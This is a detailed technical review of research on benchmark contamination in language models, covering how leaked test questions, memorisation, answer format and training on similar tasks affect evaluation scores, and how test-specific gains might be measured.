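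On XQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, three of the four models scored higher at full exposure than with no exposure, but Mistral's score fell from 0.30 to 0.11. XQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer, so remembering the answer helps a model less.

Abbas and colleagues note that a higher dose also meant more training in total, so they can't attribute the whole rise to exposure. Gemma 3 1B went from 22.0% to 28.4% on a test where guessing gives 25%, a gain that could just as easily come from learning the format as from remembering answers. They measured both verbatim recall and scores, and their MMLU results agree with those of Yao and colleagues, but without held-out test questions they can't show that the gains were specific to the leaked questions.

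Completion tests also tend to miss reworded items when the model did see the originals. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, collected items that models could complete exactly, and found that a completion test flagged fewer than 20% of them after rewording. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, measured both score advantage and detection, and found that scores stayed inflated while detectors became less effective.

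### Gains that return after clean training

The other experiments tested models soon after exposure. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim studied how contamination affects models after long clean training, followed by the further training that developers normally apply before release. They used base versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma 3, with 1 and 4 billion. They continued pretraining each model on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics, once with contamination and once without. The contaminated runs included five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions, all within the first 2 billion tokens.

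The contaminated models' scores jumped after the exposure and then fell. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the gap between contaminated and clean models was close to zero, which is consistent with other evidence of forgetting during pretraining.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained each pair of models further on the benchmarks' separate training questions, which contained no test items. They used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions in one version and GRPO in the other. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several attempts at each question, here 16. After this clean training, the contaminated models led by more than 2 points, and by as much as 4, in every comparison but one. The exception was the smallest Qwen model on GSM8K after supervised fine-tuning.

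Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the models on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K questions, and on HumanEval. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models led almost entirely on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also led on GSMPlus and HumanEval, though by less. The gap between their leads on GSM8K and GSMPlus increased with model size after supervised fine-tuning but decreased with model size after GRPO. The researchers conclude that the leaked information had been hidden rather than erased, and that GRPO turned some of it into more general skill.

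Familiarity with the prompt format is a competing explanation. The leaked questions appeared in exactly the prompt that the evaluation used, and Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that this contributed to the broader gains after GRPO. GRPO used a different template, which may have given the contaminated models an advantage on any question in the evaluation's format. Format is a less likely explanation for the gap after supervised fine-tuning, because that stage used the evaluation prompt and so gave the clean models plenty of practice with it.

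The gaps are also small relative to their uncertainty. Kocyigit and Yildirim state that their 95% confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions and omit variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data can end with somewhat different scores, and a lucky contaminated run could produce a gap of its own. Even the uncertainty they include is considerable. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so if both models score around 50%, their formula gives:

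1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,319) ≈ 3.8 percentage points

A gap of 2 points is well within that margin. The formula may overstate this part of the uncertainty, because it treats the two scores as independent although both models answer the same questions. The gaps also nearly all exceed 2 points in the same direction, which suggests a real effect. But both kinds of further training started from the same pair of pretrained models, so the results for each pair do not confirm the effect independently. Repeating the whole procedure with several random seeds would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

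The effect of fine-tuning may also depend on how many copies of the test the model has seen. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the training questions of MATH lowered the loss on its test questions when the model had seen fewer than ten copies of the test, but raised it after heavier contamination. Clean fine-tuning therefore doesn't always strengthen what a model retained from leaked test questions.

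Kocyigit and Yildirim did not test verbatim recall at any stage. It is plausible that their models could not recite the questions after seeing five copies early in training and then 23 billion tokens of other text, but the later training that reopened the score gap might also have brought back some of the wording. Their study is evidence that an advantage can reappear after it seemed to have gone, but it does not show whether this can happen without verbatim recall. Models released by Wei and colleagues could be used to test this. Their pretraining data included known numbers of copies of several benchmarks, from none to 256 per question, and otherwise identical models were released without the benchmarks. Researchers could give both versions the same clean fine-tuning, then measure scores and recitation on the same questions.

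## Memorised answers that do not raise scores

A model can also memorise a benchmark's answers without scoring higher on it. The Anti-Hack score counts every recited item as wrong, on the assumption that memorising answers always raises scores. In other experiments, contamination raises scores, but the gain disappears when the wording changes, which supports the view that a benchmark advantage depends on verbatim memory.

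### Memorisation and exploitation in BERT

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measured how well a model remembers test answers and, separately, how much that memory helps it. They used BERT, an older type of model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. They pretrained it on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled examples from a benchmark. Most of their experiments used SST-5, where the task is to grade the sentiment of a sentence on a five-point scale. They inserted 1,000 test examples with their correct labels and held out another 1,000. Then they fine-tuned the model on the benchmark's training examples and tested it. Their two measures are:

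memorisation = accuracy on inserted examples − accuracy on held-out examples, before fine-tuning

exploitation = accuracy on inserted examples − accuracy on held-out examples, after fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning, the model is given a sentence with its label hidden, and the label to which it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. This measure of memorisation is narrower than one that counts any rise in a text's probability, because it covers only labels that one particular prompt elicits. Exploitation is close to benchmark advantage, but it compares the same model's performance on two groups of examples, so any benefit that carried over to the held-out examples would cancel out.

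Both measures rose with the number of copies. With 60 million tokens of Wikipedia and 200 copies, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. But with 100 copies and 600 million tokens, memorisation was 15 points and exploitation less than 1. The model still remembered some of the labels, but after fine-tuning it was hardly more accurate on those examples than on new ones.

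Either measure could exceed the other, depending on when the copies appeared in training. When Magar and Schwartz put all the copies in the first third of pretraining, exploitation reached 17 points and exceeded memorisation. The model had apparently retained information about the labels that fine-tuning brought out but the hidden-label test did not. When the copies came in the last third, memorisation stayed fairly high and exploitation disappeared. This is partly due to the learning rate, which falls during BERT's training. With a constant rate, late copies produced more of both.

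Magar and Schwartz do not explain why memorised labels sometimes fail to help. One possible reason is that fine-tuning usually gives BERT a new output layer, and a label that the model has stored as a prediction for a hidden word may not influence what that layer learns. Chance also plays a part, since exploitation varied with the random seed for fine-tuning. Two of the three seeds that produced the most exploitation were among the three worst on held-out examples.

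### Answers tied to one format

People usually test current models without fine-tuning them for each benchmark, so BERT's results may not apply to them. But Wei and colleagues found a similar separation in models they pretrained on data with test questions inserted. One of their benchmarks was WinoGrande, in which a model fills a blank with one of two options. An item might read "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too large." Wei and colleagues inserted some items as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions with the answer.

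The models did worse on items they had trained on than on unseen items when the test used the other format. For items inserted as multiple-choice questions and tested as sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. The models also did worse than on unseen items when one decisive word in a memorised sentence was changed. In the example, changing "large" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a model that has learned to associate the sentence with "trophy" will presumably get the new version wrong.

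A memorised item can therefore leave a score unchanged or lower it, depending on how the test presents the item. The Anti-Hack score may correct for an advantage the model did not have.

### Up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test

In most contamination experiments, the model chooses between given answers. Schaeffer and colleagues instead had models write out solutions in their study of competition mathematics, which also appeared as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters from scratch on educational web pages, at 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test into this data. The test has 5,000 problems with worked solutions, or about 1.4 million tokens. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies. Models of the same size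 had the same number of training tokens, so the copies replaced web text.

The largest model, with 344 million parameters, trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so one copy made up 0.02% of its data, 100 copies 2% and 3,162 copies 64%. For the smallest model, 100 copies made up 21%, and 3,162 copies would not have fitted into the data of any model but the largest. These shares are very high. Even the 0.02% for one copy is about six times the share of one copy in the 774-million-parameter run by Bordt and colleagues.

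A single copy had a clear effect on the loss. To judge its size, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss of models of different sizes:

loss on the test = floor + a × (training computation)^(−b)

The floor is the loss that would remain after unlimited training of the same kind. For clean data, the estimated floor was 3.594 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2.7% for each correct token. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test already had a lower loss than that. With 316 copies, the estimated floor fell to 0.0347, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 97%.

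The figure for clean data is extrapolated from a few small models, so it is weak evidence of what a larger model, or one trained on more mathematics, could reach. But the comparison shows that one copy of the test had a substantial effect on the models. They had memorised the test by the definition based on probability.

Models trained on up to about ten copies of the test solved roughly as few problems as models trained on none. Near 100 copies, accuracy jumped nearly to its maximum. With one to ten copies, then, the models had memorised the test but could not recite its solutions or use them to score higher.

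Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one that reworded the text but kept the numbers, and one that kept the wording but changed the numbers and therefore the answers. The gains disappeared at every model size and every level of contamination they report for this test, up to 316 copies. The highest score on either version was 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000, from a model with no contamination.

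### Why a long solution breaks down

A loss can fall a long way before a model solves anything, because a recited solution has to survive every token, and MATH solutions range from 15 to 1,949 tokens. But the risk of a wrong token changes along the way. The further a model gets into a memorised solution, the more text it has to identify which solution it is reciting. Schaeffer and colleagues found that in most of their models the loss falls with the position t in the solution:

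loss at token t ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

E is the part that never goes away, A sets the size of the part that shrinks, and α sets how quickly it shrinks. Adding up the losses over T tokens gives the chance of sampling the whole solution:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E × (T − 1) − A × (T^(1−α) − 1) ÷ (1 − α))

The result depends on which term dominates. The table shows three invented models that are equally good at reciting 100 tokens.

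| Loss at token t | 100 tokens | 400 tokens | 1,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0182 throughout | 17% | 0.07% | 1 in 4 trillion |
| 0.1 ÷ t^0.5 | 17% | 2.2% | 0.04% |
| 1 ÷ t^1.5 | 17% | 15% | 14% |

In the first model, which Schaeffer and colleagues call exponentially fast decoherence, every further token carries the same risk of error, so the chance of reproducing the whole answer shrinks exponentially with its length. In the second, brittle memorisation, the risk per token falls, but so slowly that the total risk still grows without limit. In the third, deterministic lock-in, the risk falls so quickly that a language model that gets the opening right will probably reproduce the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues observed deterministic lock-in only at high contamination.

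Temperature, a sampling setting, strongly affects this process. At a temperature of 1, the program draws tokens with the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most probable token more strongly, and a temperature of 0 is equivalent to greedy decoding. Suppose that at every step the correct token has a probability of 90% and a single alternative has 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the correct token's probability rises to 98.8%. The chance of reciting 100 tokens correctly is then 29%, compared with 0.003% at a temperature of 1.

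The measured scores follow this pattern, staying stable up to a temperature of 0.56 and then falling quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 halved the already low accuracy of models trained on ten copies or fewer, but cut the accuracy of models trained on 1,000 copies by a factor of up to 40, to the level of uncontaminated models. When the largest model had been trained on 316 copies, the same change reduced its accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% at 400 tokens. With greedy decoding, solution length made almost no difference to the accuracy of heavily contaminated models.

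### Whether the gains were only memorisation

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that contamination improved the scores through memorisation rather than better mathematics. For the models they trained, the reworded problems are good evidence of this. A reworded problem has the same answer as the original, so a model that could not do any mathematics could still get it right by recognising the problem and recalling the solution. Even after 316 copies, the models did not do this, and what they had stored helped only when the wording was very close to the original.

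The renumbered problems are weaker evidence, because solving them takes mathematical skill that these models lack. If contamination had doubled a model's chance of solving a new problem from 0.02% to 0.04%, the model would solve two problems in 5,000 instead of one, a difference indistinguishable from chance. For a model that starts at 40%, a rise to 42% would mean 100 more correct answers. The test rules out a large transferable gain, but it could not detect a small one in models this weak.

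Loss on renumbered problems would be a more sensitive measure than accuracy, but Schaeffer and colleagues report it only for models they fine-tuned on MATH's separate training problems. Fine-tuning lowered this loss in 14 of 17 conditions. Comparing the loss of contaminated and clean models before fine-tuning would show whether the copies taught the models anything about new problems.

Fine-tuning has, however, raised the scores of larger models. After training on reworded GSM8K questions, Llama 2 13B scored close to perfect on the originals. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on half of MuSR, and its score on the other half rose by about 20 points. They call this shallow generalisation because such gains extended to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

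These experiments differ from the MATH study in several ways. Model size is the obvious one, but it can hardly be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues mixed reworded MMLU questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the models still failed the original questions. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* used models as small as 500 million parameters, and its contaminated models led on altered GSM8K questions after reinforcement learning.

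The models' ability before exposure is a more promising explanation. The models in that study, like those of Spiesberger and colleagues, had been through their developers' pretraining before they were exposed to any inserted test questions. A model that can already double a number and subtract can use a leaked solution as one more example of a method, while a model without those skills can at best store the solution as a string of tokens.

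The training stage probably matters too. Fine-tuning concentrates on the benchmark and comes just before the test, whereas in pretraining the questions are scattered through unrelated text. Wei and colleagues suspect that a handful of test examples in pretraining is too few for a model to learn the task. Rewording itself did not prevent learning, since the same models learned facts about invented people from reworded biographies. The 8-billion-parameter version recalled those facts from the name alone more accurately than one trained on many exact copies.

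Too little exposure cannot explain the failure on MATH, because the test made up as much as 65% of the training data in the altered-problem experiment. Very heavy exposure might explain it, if repeating one wording many times ties the memory to that wording. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, found the reverse on a small scale. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on addition problems and tested it on three unfamiliar phrasings. It averaged 71.0% when each problem had appeared four times in one phrasing, and 61.4% when each had appeared once in each of four phrasings. This result may not apply to MATH, because Llama 2 could already add and four repetitions are far fewer than 316.

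Finally, the answer format affects how much a model must remember for its score to rise. MuSR and MMLU are multiple-choice, so a faint memory can be enough to change the model's choice, while MATH requires a solution that may run to hundreds of tokens. However, gains can persist after a change of wording even when models write out their working, as they did on GSM8K.

Rewording can also make a question harder or easier. Before any fine-tuning, the Llama model that Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested did much better when asked to "find the sum of" two numbers than when told to "perform an addition operation" on them. After fine-tuning, it sometimes scored higher on new sums in an easy phrasing than on sums from its training data in a hard one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models fail some original questions but answer their paraphrases correctly, as well as the reverse.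 A drop of a few points on reworded questions may therefore have nothing to do with memorisation. On MATH, however, accuracy fell from near its maximum to almost zero, which is far too large a drop to explain by differences in difficulty between wordings.

The premise that a useful memory is also reproducible is nearly true for models that cannot do the task at all, because such a model has to recite the solution to reach the answer. However, it recites the solution when given the problem, whereas the usual completion test withholds part of the problem and checks whether the model can supply it. Even for these models, a test should check whether the model can reproduce the solution. The premise has much less support for models that are already competent.

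### What overlap with the training data can show

Nobody has run controlled experiments of this kind on the largest models, because each comparison would require a second full training run. Their developers have instead searched the training data for benchmark text and compared scores on items with and without a match. The usual measure is the estimated performance gain:

estimated gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the items without a match

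In 2024, Meta published such an analysis for Llama 3. Meta flagged a benchmark item if a large enough part of it was covered by eight-token sequences that also appeared in the pretraining data. The table shows some of the results, with gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | Gain, 8B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
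| PiQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

It is tempting to read the table as showing that Llama 3 exploited its exposure to HellaSwag and got almost nothing from its exposure to Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. But the estimated gain is not a benchmark advantage. The score on the whole benchmark is an average of the two groups, so the formula amounts to:

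estimated gain = share flagged × (score on flagged items − score on unflagged items)

For HellaSwag, a gain of 14.8 with 85% of items flagged means the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 17 points higher on the flagged items than on the others. If the flagged items were 17 points easier, a model that had never seen them would produce the same estimate. This is quite possible, since text that resembles much other text on the web is also easier to predict. If the flagged questions in Natural Questions were harder, the estimate could hide an advantage. Alternatively, there may be little advantage, because a model can learn the same facts from other pages and a match may cover a question without its answer.

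*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, contains a simple check for this bias. GPT-3 scored lower on PiQA after its developers removed the items that matched its training data. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the developers suspected that the matching items were easier.

The same check casts some doubt on the HellaSwag figures for Llama 3. In controlled experiments, larger models gain more from the same exposure, but these figures are almost identical for the models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The check is not conclusive, because the largest models answer most HellaSwag questions correctly anyway and have less room to improve. Exposure can raise scores on this benchmark, as Wei and colleagues showed with a single copy, but the overlap analysis cannot show how much of the 14.8 points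 comes from exposure.

Meta's method largely followed *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, in which Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of flagging contaminated items on 13 benchmarks and seven models. For the largest model, Llama 1 65B, they estimated gains from contamination of about 25 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 on HumanEval, much more than developers had usually reported. They argue that earlier analyses had flagged the wrong items, for example by looking only for long matches.

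Singh and colleagues' method cannot show that a model was exposed to a benchmark and did not benefit, as they acknowledge. For each model and benchmark, they set the threshold for flagging items at the point where the estimated gain is most clearly distinguishable from chance. This assumes that real contamination affects scores, so a match that makes no difference counts as a false alarm. On GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, a lenient threshold flagged up to about 90% of items for the Pythia models, with no significant gain. The matches may have been meaningless, or the models may have been too weak to benefit from real ones.

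A match between a benchmark question and the training data may contain very little of the question. One GSM8K question asks how many wheels remain after someone assembles 57 toy cars and 73 toy motorcycles. The closest text in Llama 1's training data contains "cars and 73 motorcycles". The two larger Llama 1 models answered correctly and the two smaller ones did not. Singh and colleagues think the match probably helped, but larger models are also more likely to solve such a problem unaided.

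On HellaSwag, the model's answer is the ending it assigns the highest probability, so a phrase from the correct ending that is common in the training data can also raise the score, even if the model never saw the question. Singh and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the estimated gain. They describe all their analyses as fundamentally correlational, and say the matter could be settled by removing the flagged items from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether its score falls by as much as estimated.

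## Which score gains are unfair

Suppose a developer retrained a model without a benchmark's data and its score on that benchmark fell by 8 points. People could still disagree about whether the original model's extra 8 points were unfair. Few would defend them if the model had only memorised answers, such as B for question 17. But if it had learned a method from the leaked solutions and could use it on other problems, the points would reflect an ability that also benefits its users.

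### Test-specific gain

People seldom care about a benchmark's own questions. They use the score to predict how a model will do on other questions that need the same skill, and a gain misleads them if it doesn't extend to those questions. The test-specific gain measures by how much:

test-specific gain = gain on the benchmark − gain on new questions of the same skill and difficulty

Suppose a model exposed to the benchmark scores 70% on it, and an otherwise identical model that wasn't exposed scores 62%. The 8-point difference is the benchmark advantage. If the two models score 65% and 62% on the new questions, 3 of those points carry over and the other 5 are the test-specific gain.

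Someone without the twin can only compare the exposed model's two scores, 70% and 65%. The difference is also 5 points, but only because the two tests are equally hard. If the new questions were harder and both models scored 4 points lower on them, comparing 70% with 61% would suggest 9 points of inflation, while the formula would still give 5. *ConStat* (2024), which proposes a statistical test for contamination, warns that a slightly harder reference test would falsely make a score look inflated. A very hard one makes the formula unreliable too, because no gain can show up on questions that both models always get wrong.

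### Past papers, puzzles and theorems

Suppose a student practises on past exam papers without seeing this year's exam, and the practice adds 6 points to their score. It would probably add 6 on any other paper of the same type, so none of the gain is test-specific. But if the practice adds only 1 point in an oral exam on the same subject, the other 5 come from familiarity with written papers. Whether those 5 points count as test-specific depends on whether answering written papers is part of the skill being tested.

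The same difficulty arises when a model has been trained on thousands of puzzles similar to those in a benchmark. Its score is a good guide for users who want that type of puzzle solved. But if the benchmark is supposed to measure reasoning in general, the score should be compared with results on other kinds of reasoning task rather than on more puzzles of the same type.

A score gain is harder to judge when the model learns theorems from leaked solutions. Suppose the solutions to eight questions in a 100-question exam leak, each using a different theorem. The model learns all eight theorems properly and gains 8 points. A new exam on the same subject has only three questions that need one of these theorems, so the model gains 3 points there. The formula again gives a test-specific gain of 5, although the model has memorised no answers. The original score is still misleading, because the exam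 was meant to sample the whole subject and the model learned the particular theorems needed for its leaked questions.

If equal exposure gives two models the same test-specific gain of 5 points, the gap between their scores is correct, but both scores are 5 points too high. The excess doesn't matter to someone choosing between the two models, but it does to someone deciding whether either is good enough to use.

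### Equivalent tasks in the training data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such cases in the training data of Olmo 3 by searching for semantic duplicates, their term for tasks that may look nothing like a test item but teach a model everything it needs to solve that item. They call training on these tasks soft contamination. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and one training example is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same algorithm solves both if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1.

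A search for shared wording would miss this pair. Spiesberger and colleagues instead used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They searched five datasets, which covered all the data from Olmo 3's later training stages and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. For each test item, they took 100 of the closest texts from each dataset and had a language model judge whether any was a duplicate.

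Every MBPP task had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. Spiesberger and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates they identified by hand.

The CodeForces figure could also be too high. The search confirmed 1,150 duplicates among up to 234,000 pairs, or about one in 200, so many of them could be false matches even if the judge rarely made that mistake. A stronger model rechecked the pairs the first one flagged, but the researchers labelled only 190 pairs by hand, too few to measure such a low error rate. On MBPP, the judge accepted about 40% of the closest texts, far too many to be mostly mistakes.

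Much of this material does not expose the model to copied test items. Only 15% of the CodeForces duplicates and 2% of the MBPP ones nearly repeat the benchmark's wording. The largest group, 63% on CodeForces and 43% on MBPP, consists of different problems that the same algorithm solves. Another MBPP task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short function that does this in another programming language. Whoever wrote that function had probably never heard of MBPP. Under the rule that Angulo and colleagues use, this is not a leak, because the function would have been in the training data even if the benchmark had been kept out.

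The filters that developers use to remove benchmark questions caught few of these pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several published methods, and the best removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. Together, the methods removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of those for MBPP. Keeping the duplicates is arguably right for a question about the volume of a sphere, since a model that had never seen the formula would be worse.

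The search also found an ordinary leak in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, which contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test puzzles word for word. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the leaked puzzles were probably the cause. But the score had risen by about 10 points in the previous stage, and they found no duplicates in that stage's data. Measuring how much the leaked puzzles contributed would require a training run without them.

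### Gains that stop at the edge of a benchmark

After fine-tuning Olmo 3 on half of MuSR's murder mysteries, Spiesberger and colleagues also tested it on TrueDetective, another set of detective puzzles. For the model trained on exact copies, the gains were:

| Test | Gain |
|---|---|
| MuSR stories used in training | 21.9 points |
| Other MuSR stories | 21.3 points |
| TrueDetective | −0.6 points |

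The test-specific gain depends almost entirely on what counts as the same skill. It is 0.6 points if the new questions in the formula are other MuSR stories, and 22.5 points if they are TrueDetective puzzles.

The gain on the other stories is not recitation, but it doesn't look like a general improvement in reasoning either, since that should also have helped with TrueDetective. A likely explanation is the stories' shared structure. A program generated each one from a tree of facts about two suspects, including their means, motive and opportunity. A model that learns to check these facts for each suspect can use the same procedure on every story of this type, but the procedure may be of little use on a mystery constructed differently.

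TrueDetective is a poor test of this, however. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before fine-tuning, and random guessing would score about 24%, so the puzzles may have been too hard for any improvement to show. The gain did spread in programming, where training on rewritten MBPP tasks raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger increase than on MBPP. A stronger model rewrote the solutions, with a comment above each line of code, and they may have taught Olmo 3 something about programming in general.

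The lower-dose runs, with four copies of each leaked story in 10,000 fine-tuning examples, suit the formula better because they included a clean version of each model. Spiesberger and colleagues tried both rewritten and exact copies. The table shows the gains in percentage points after ten passes, with the stories left out of training serving as the new questions.

| Model | Copies | Gain on leaked stories | Gain on other stories | Test-specific gain |
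|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | exact | 23.0 | 0.2 | 22.8 |
| Olmo 3 7B | rewritten | 16.9 | 11.4 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | exact | 38.8 | 6.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | rewritten | 13.2 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | exact | 37.7 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | rewritten | 15.3 | 11.4 | 3.9 |

The gain from exact copies was mostly specific to the test, while most of the gain from rewritten copies extended to the other stories. The 3 to 6 points that did not extend could be chance, given how few stories there were.

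Spiesberger and colleagues describe this dose as realistic, but they derived it from MBPP, which consists of basic exercises that programmers write all the time. About 40% of the 0.1% of training texts closest to a given MBPP task were duplicates of it, which is 4 in 10,000 of all training texts. The search found no duplicates for MuSR.

The gain on the other stories also raises doubts about whether "contamination" is the right word, because none of the training stories duplicated them. The training stories were only similar puzzles with worked solutions, and 125 newly generated mysteries might have helped as much. The similar texts that barely changed the MuSR score don't rule this out, because they were not murder mysteries of this kind. Training on new stories from the same generator would show whether it is true. If the gain were the same, removing test items from the training data could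 not prevent it.

Spiesberger and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own work: if developers can train models on every common task, they may no longer need models that can handle unfamiliar ones. They accept this as a legitimate aim, but argue that developers who pursue it should say so openly. They add that a model that only connects familiar examples may still fail where a model with a general skill would succeed.

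### Training on the test task

Developers can prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. For example, some developers add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more systematic method, which ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and trains on the highest-ranked ones. Even these documents are only moderately similar to the examples, so the method is far from copying the test.

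Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much such preparation matters by comparing 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. They fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = guessing rate + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is the level of computation below which models score no better than chance. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same computation. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

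They then gave every model the same preparation. For MMLU, this was three passes over about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved far more, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both benchmarks, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the explanation by creating a similar lead on purpose. After one pass over the same data, older models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than their unprepared versions. When both versions then received the full preparation, the difference almost disappeared.

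Leaked questions could also have given newer models an advantage, but another experiment makes them less likely to be the main cause. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag under the usual method, which scores each possible answer by its probability. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the answers as options and had the models choose one, newer models led by 12 and 11 points respectively. On MMLU, switching from listed options to probability scoring removed the lead. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice questions without knowing more. This doesn't rule out leaks, since Wei and colleagues found that a memorised answer may help in only one format.

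A completion test could not have detected this advantage. If a model has never seen the MMLU questions, it will fail to recite them, and the tester will correctly conclude that it was not exposed to them. But 7 points of its score may still come from practice with the format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think it is futile to ban such practice, and propose giving all models the same preparation before comparing them. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not forbid altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up. The analogy is imperfect, because a benchmark score is supposed to indicate how a model would do on other tasks, while a medal is only for the race itself. But it fits the problem of ranking models, and the researchers point out that people usually adapt base models before using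 them.

Preparing models equally requires suitable training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the training set with a single benchmark question, then applies reinforcement learning to the remaining questions, which also serve as the test. After this training, model rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, a related benchmark, became much more alike. A rule against any exposure would invalidate every score produced this way.

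Equal preparation does not remove the effect of a leak either. Kocyigit and Yildirim gave contaminated and clean models the same fine-tuning, and the contaminated ones scored higher. Fine-tuning can make the models similarly familiar with a type of question, but a model that has seen the actual questions may keep its advantage.

### Whether to accept the score

The strictest position is that any exposure to test items voids a score. Outsiders usually can't measure how much a leak helped, so the safe course is to keep test items out of training and discard the result if that fails. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares each of its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for overlap in meaning as well as wording, because reuse would make real improvement hard to distinguish from memorisation.

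This rule is a sensible precaution, but it is often wrong as a judgement on a finished model. Bordt and colleagues found that a dozen copies of a question could leave no measurable advantage after long training. If semantic duplicates count as exposure, the rule would also void Olmo 3's score on MBPP because of code that people wrote for unrelated reasons. The rule also penalises openness, since a developer that kept its data secret would keep its score. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the leaks in Olmo 3 only because its developers publish their data, so they warn against treating the model as unusually contaminated.

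*ConStat* defines contamination as inflated performance that does not carry over to real use of the skill, whatever the cause, so only test-specific gain matters. This definition would cover the gains on MATH, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* attributes to superficial memorisation, but not the part of a leak that reinforcement learning turns into broader skill. It matches what most people want from a score. However, measuring test-specific gain requires somebody to choose new questions, and on MuSR that choice changed the result from 0.6 points to 22.5. A developer could pick questions from the same generator and report almost no inflation. The measure is only as good as the argument that the new test represents what users need, so anyone who reports a test-specific gain should name the new test they used.

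Equal exposure to test questions can still distort a ranking, because it does not produce equal gains. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, training on four copies of each question helped the largest model 15 points more than the smallest, so a comparison of their scores would have been 15 points out. This counts against the view that only unequal exposure matters for rankings. That view goes further than Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who defend equal practice on the task but still regard training on test data as wrongful.

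## An experiment to test whether advantage can exist without reproduction

The translation experiments are the best evidence so far that exposure to a benchmark can raise a model's accuracy even when the model can't recite it, but Yao and colleagues measured recall only in English and gave their control model no extra training. Researchers could close these gaps with existing methods by training one model on text that includes benchmark questions, training an otherwise identical model on the same text without them, and measuring both recitation and accuracy on every question.

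### The twins

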